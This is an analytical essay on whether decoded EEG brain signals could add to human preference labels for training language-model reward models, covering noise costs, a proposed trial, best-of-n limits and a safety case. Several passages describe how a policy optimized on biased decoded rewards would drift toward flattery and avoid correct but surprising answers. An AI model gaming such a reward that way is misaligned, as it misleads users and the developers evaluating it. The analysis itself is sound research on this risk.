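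Brains differ, so a decoder works best on the people it was trained on. *A generic error-related potential classifier based on simulated subjects* found that decoders fitted to one person beat those fitted to other people. Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, found the same with a different technique, infrared measurement of blood flow at the front of the brain. They used decoders to classify whether each of 25 people was seeing an agent play well or badly. The average F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, was 67% with these two levels of performance and 46% with three. Calibrating on a small sample from each new person raised the scores by 17% and 41% respectively.

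### Robots, games and language models trained on brain signals

Agents can learn from decoders this poor. Akinola and colleagues calibrated each person's decoder on about 600 robot moves, then collected 1,000 decoded labels and trained a rough policy on them. This policy guided the robot early in training, and an ordinary reward for reaching the goal gradually took over. According to Poole and Lee, the method beat training without brain signals when decoding accuracy was above 65%, and results were mixed below that. Xu and colleagues trained decoders on one simple game and used them on others. They tested five participants and report that agents learned 2.25 times faster.

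Kim (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, trained a simulated robot arm to move a can past obstacles. Late in training, the arm succeeded 39% of the time with feedback decoded from EEG, compared with 54% with a detailed hand-written reward and 0% with a reward only for success and penalties for collisions. The decoder was typically 70% to 90% accurate on people it hadn't been trained on. The EEG came from an older dataset of 12 people watching a different robot, so the experiment shows that labels this noisy can train a policy, but not that people watching this arm would produce useful brain signals.

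In all three experiments, the task also supplied a reward that didn't depend on the brain signals. A chatbot developer usually has no such reward to correct the decoder's mistakes. An experiment described by Poole and Lee comes closer to the developer's situation. People watched two clips of an agent and silently decided which they preferred. The computer then picked one at random, and an ErrP indicated that the person had preferred the other clip. Decoding was only 67% accurate, yet agents trained this way did only slightly worse than agents trained on stated preferences.

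The evidence for language models is thin. Harada and Oseki used EEG recordings of 12 people reading 400 sentences from movie reviews to train GPT-2-large, a 774-million-parameter model, to write positive reviews. Their decoder took both the text and the EEG as input. It was 82.9% accurate, compared with 79.3% from the text alone and 75.4% when random numbers replaced the EEG. The trained model did about as well as one trained on human ratings, but that comparison used 506 pairs made from only 47 sentences. In addition, the readers were judging whether each sentence was positive, not which of two sentences they preferred.

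*VLFEEDBACK-EEG* is the study closest to the developer's question, because it tested whether adding EEG improves existing reward models. Real EEG was more useful than noise, but the reward models with EEG did no better than the reward models alone.

In *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) decoded, with 80.7% accuracy, whether ten people were satisfied with an image. When the decoder detected dissatisfaction, a language model rewrote the prompt and the image generator tried again. The share of satisfactory images from GPT-4o rose from 65% on the first attempt to 92%, but some or all of the improvement may come from the extra attempts. The decoding accuracy is also optimistic, because they dropped trials in which people rated the same image inconsistently. They also used the moment people pressed a button to locate the relevant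 stretch of EEG, and passive readers don't press a button.

No published experiment seems to have trained a current large language model on brain-derived judgments of its own answers.

### What random errors cost

Suppose people choose answer A over answer B with probability $q$, and the decoder reports the opposite of a reader's choice with probability $p$, regardless of what the answers contain. The decoded labels then favor A with probability

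$$q'=(1-p)\,q+p\,(1-q)=\tfrac12+(1-2p)\left(q-\tfrac12\right)$$

Decoding therefore shrinks A's lead over an even split by a factor of $1-2p$. To recover the true lead, the developer divides the observed one by $1-2p$, but this also divides the chance error by $1-2p$, which makes it larger. If $q$ is near 50%, the standard error from $n$ decoded labels is about

$$\frac{0.5}{(1-2p)\sqrt n}$$

while $n$ stated choices would give $0.5/\sqrt n$. Matching the precision of stated choices therefore takes $1/(1-2p)^2$ times as many labels.

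The table shows what this means for a developer who adds a million decoded labels to a million stated comparisons. The last column assumes that error falls with the square root of the amount of data.

| Decoder accuracy | Decoded labels needed to replace one stated choice | Stated choices that a million decoded labels are worth | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 25 | 40,000 | 2% |
| 70% | 6.25 | 160,000 | 7% |
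| 80% | 2.8 | 360,000 | 14% |
| 90% | 1.6 | 640,000 | 22% |

These figures are the best case, because decoding errors increase the number of labels needed by a larger factor when most people prefer the same option. If 95% of people prefer A, decoding at 70% accuracy multiplies the number of labels needed by about 29, since decoding errors far outnumber the real choices of B.

Random flips don't change which answer ranks higher, but they make reward gaps look smaller. At 70% accuracy, a true gap of 1 looks like 0.37 and a gap of 3 looks like 0.76. If the developer pools both kinds of label without correcting for this, answers judged mostly by EEG readers will seem closer in quality than they are. The developer can avoid this by including $p$ in the choice model.

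Real decoders miss errors more often than they raise false alarms. In the two-clip experiment, these missed errors don't favor either clip, because the computer picks one at random. The chance of a wrong label is therefore 1 minus the balanced accuracy. For the decoder that detected 69.31% of errors and recognized 97.77% of correct events, the balanced accuracy is 83.5%, so replacing each stated choice would take 2.2 decoded labels. Using the overall accuracy of 96.67% instead would have given 1.15.

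### Errors that more data do not remove

The derivation fails if the decoder's errors depend on what the answers contain. Suppose a user asks whether people use only 10% of their brains. The correct answer is no, which surprises readers who believe the myth. Say 80% of readers prefer the correct answer when asked, but the decoder misclassifies some of their surprise as disapproval, so only 40% of decoded labels favor it. Increasing the number of decoded labels from 100 to a million would shrink the margin of error from about 10 percentage points to 0.1, leaving the developer almost certain that most readers prefer the incorrect answer.

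Adding such labels can be worse than leaving them out. If the developer pools them with stated choices, the correct answer loses its majority once there are more than three decoded labels for each stated one. This ratio is easy to exceed, because passive feedback is appealing precisely when there could be a lot of it. The same bias would favor flattery, since people are rarely surprised to be told they are right.

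Systematic error could also come from sources other than surprise. *Error awareness as evidence accumulation* found a stronger brain signal for mistakes that people reported making than for those they didn't report. If the same is true of mistakes in text they read, labels from EEG will penalize obvious faults and miss subtle ones. A decoder that also takes the text as input, like that of Harada and Oseki, can make the same mistake about an answer whoever reads it, so averaging over readers won't correct it.

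An agreement rate can't separate the two kinds of error. If a quarter of the pairs are surprising, a decoder that is right 80% of the time on familiar answers and 40% of the time on surprising ones is right 70% of the time overall, the same as a decoder that is right 70% of the time on every kind of answer.

### What theory settles before any recording

The bounds are vacuous for the developer's reward model, but they rank the options correctly if the decoder's errors are random. In the most favorable linear case from earlier, a million stated comparisons gave a bound of 0.33. If the decoder is 70% accurate, replacing those comparisons with a million decoded labels raises the bound to about 0.82, while adding the decoded labels to them lowers it to 0.31. The developer should therefore keep the human comparisons and expect little benefit from adding decoded labels. If the decoder's errors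 are systematic, this ranking can be wrong, because the linear bound has no mismatch term like that of Shi and colleagues.

Identifiability gives a more general reason to expect little from brain signals. If the developer trains the decoder to predict stated preferences, even a perfect decoder would report what readers would have said. It would add more judgments of a kind the developer already has, with the same blind spots and bias toward flattery.

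A brain signal would have to provide useful information that a stated choice doesn't. The most promising possibility is severity, since stated comparisons can't show how bad a terrible outcome is. Poole and Lee cite attempts to detect the severity of an error from ErrPs, which might in principle provide this information. But a stronger reaction could also reflect surprise at a rarer event, so the developer would first have to rule that out.

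Collecting brain signals also takes a lot of time. Participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues completed 130 trials in about an hour and a half. At that rate, a million judgments would take about 11,500 hours, and reading two answers takes longer than looking at an image. Someone who has just compared two answers can also press a button with almost no extra effort, which is worth about six decoded labels at 70% accuracy. Brain signals make economic sense mainly if people are already wearing electrodes for another reason or can't easily press a button, like the people with impairments for whom Zhang and colleagues designed their system.

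### The trial

A full-scale test would probably miss the benefit. Suppose the current policy has a regret of 0.3, all of it due to limited data. Cutting that regret by 7% would raise the true reward by about 0.02, so people would prefer the new policy 50.5% of the time. Detecting so small a preference would take about 68,000 stated judgments, which would be as useful for training as 425,000 decoded ones.

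The developer can learn more from a small trial, because extra labels matter more when there are few to begin with. The numbers below are illustrative. A hundred people each compare 125 pairs of answers while wearing electrodes, and state a choice after each pair. The developer labels each person's reactions using a decoder trained only on the others. This produces 12,500 pairs with both a decoded and a stated preference.

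Suppose the decoded labels agree with people's stated choices 70% of the time. If the decoder's successes on the same person have a correlation of 0.05, the margin of error on that rate is about 2.2 percentage points. Replacing one stated choice would then take between 5 and 8 decoded labels.

Next, the developer tests whether the signal reflects disapproval or surprise. In some blocks, one answer in five contains a planted mistake. In others, four in five do, so correct answers are unusual. A signal of disapproval should follow the mistakes in both kinds of block, while a signal of surprise should shift toward the correct answers when mistakes become common. None of the experiments above makes this comparison, although it requires no new technology.

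The developer then trains several reward models, each starting from the same 2,000 stated comparisons:

- One gets nothing more.
- One also gets the 12,500 decoded labels.
- One gets the stated choices for those 12,500 pairs, with 30% of them reversed at random.
- One gets labels from the same decoder after the developer has shuffled the EEG between pairs.

If the decoder's errors are random, the model with decoded labels should do about as well on held-out human comparisons as the model with randomly reversed labels. Suppose the model with decoded labels gets 63% of them right and the other gets 66%. That three-point gap is evidence of systematic error, and more recordings would not close it. If the model with shuffled EEG also gets 63%, the decoder's useful information came from the text, and the developer does not need to record EEG.

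Only if the decoded labels pass these checks is it worth running the larger comparison of policies described earlier.

How the developer uses the EEG also matters. The reward model in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) needs mouse movements and gaze as input, so people must read the new answers in each round of training. If the developer instead uses the decoder to write labels and fits an ordinary reward model to them, that model can score any number of new answers without a reader. But the labels then describe only the old answers, and the policy may start producing answers unlike them.

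### How far to optimize

A reward model that passes the trial will still be wrong about some answers, so the developer needs a limit on optimization. The developer should measure the correlation between the model's scores and trusted judgments across the reference policy's answers to the same prompt. Trusted judgments are ratings from people who have time to check the facts and never wore electrodes. With eight answers to each of 500 prompts, the margin of error on a correlation of 0.6 is about 0.02.

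By the worst-case formula of Liu and colleagues, if scores are normally distributed, this correlation of 0.6 guarantees that best-of-4 selection improves true reward by at least 0.24 standard deviations. With best-of-8, the guaranteed change is just below zero, and with best-of-16 the policy could end up 0.57 standard deviations worse than the reference policy. Best-of-4 is therefore the sensible starting point, and it also caps any increase in harm at a factor of four.

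If adding EEG raised the correlation from 0.60 to 0.62, the guaranteed improvement from best-of-4 would rise from 0.24 to 0.27. The developer can compare that small gain with the price of the recordings before training any policy.

### The weakest claim

A safety case for adding the signals might have as its top claim that the new policy gives seriously wrong advice no more often than the current one. The developer would have to support at least these claims:

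1. The decoder works on people it was not trained on.
2. The signal reflects disapproval, including for answers that readers don't expect.
3. The readers' judgments resemble those of the people who will use the system.
4. The policy stays within the best-of-4 limit.
5. The release tests would detect an increase in seriously wrong advice.

Claim 4 is nearly certain, because it follows from how the selection works. The trial gives direct evidence for claim 1. Claim 2 is the weakest, because no published work supports it for written answers and optimization makes it less likely to hold. A policy that scores well by avoiding surprise will give readers fewer surprising answers, including surprising answers that are correct, and this won't be visible in the average score.

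Suppose the developer is 95% confident in each of the other four claims and 60% confident in claim 2. If the claims are independent, the chance that all five are true is about 49%. If the surprise test raised confidence in claim 2 to 90%, that chance would rise to 73%. Raising confidence in each of the other four to 99% instead would increase it only to 58%, so the surprise test is the better use of money.

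### How AI-written labels won acceptance

Developers faced a similar decision when they began replacing some human labels with AI-generated ones. The published case for doing so rested on tests and cost, not on a regret bound. In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced "constitutional AI", which used AI labels for harmlessness and human labels for helpfulness, and had crowdworkers compare the resulting models. In 2023, Lee and colleagues found that people liked summaries from policies trained on AI labels about as much as summaries from policies trained on human labels.

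AI labels often differ from human ones. Harada and Oseki cite disagreement rates of up to 10%, 22% and 46% in three experiments. If a 22% disagreement were random, a developer would need about three times as many labels, which hardly matters when each label costs almost nothing. Systematic error is the greater risk, because an AI judge that overrates longer answers or the answer shown first will do so every time. Testers can find such a bias in finished policies only if they think to look for it.

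AI labels are also the obvious alternative to EEG. Harada and Oseki treated their text-only decoder, which was 79.3% accurate, as a form of AI feedback. If all errors were random, raising accuracy to 82.9% by adding EEG would cut the number of labels needed by about a fifth. But each of those labels would require a person to read while wearing electrodes, and the text-only decoder needs no reader. AI labels spread on imperfect evidence partly because they were so cheap to produce and test, whereas brain signals lack even that evidence and are more expensive to collect.

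### Five approaches to one decision

All five approaches favor keeping the human comparisons for now, and none justifies buying a million decoded labels. All are compatible with a small trial, but only some specify what the trial should measure. The thresholds in the table come from the illustrative figures above.

| Approach | Required inputs | Verdict | What would reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
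| Disregard present bounds | The size of the network and dataset, to show that the bound is vacuous | Do not cite a bound for or against EEG; decide on other evidence | A numerical bound for deep reward models that is small enough to matter and has assumptions the developer can check |
| Use the structure of the theory | What readers can see; the decoder's error rate; whether its errors are random | Never use EEG as the only source; expect a small gain from adding it | Evidence that EEG reveals something stated choices don't, such as how severe a mistake is |
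| Decide by tests | New readers, stated choices for the same pairs, shuffled EEG, and repeated training runs | Run the small trial and keep the current feedback meanwhile | Decoded labels that do as well as randomly reversed ones, followed by a policy that people prefer |
| Limit optimization | Correlation with trusted judgments; the reference policy's rate of harm | If the trial succeeds, use the new reward model with best-of-4 at most | A correlation above about 0.76, which would support best-of-16, or below 0.42, which would not support even best-of-4 |
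| Require a safety case | Evidence for each claim, and outside reviewers to look for defeaters | Do not release a policy trained on EEG yet, because claim 2 has no support | A signal that still follows mistakes when mistakes are common, replicated on new people and on the new policy's answers |
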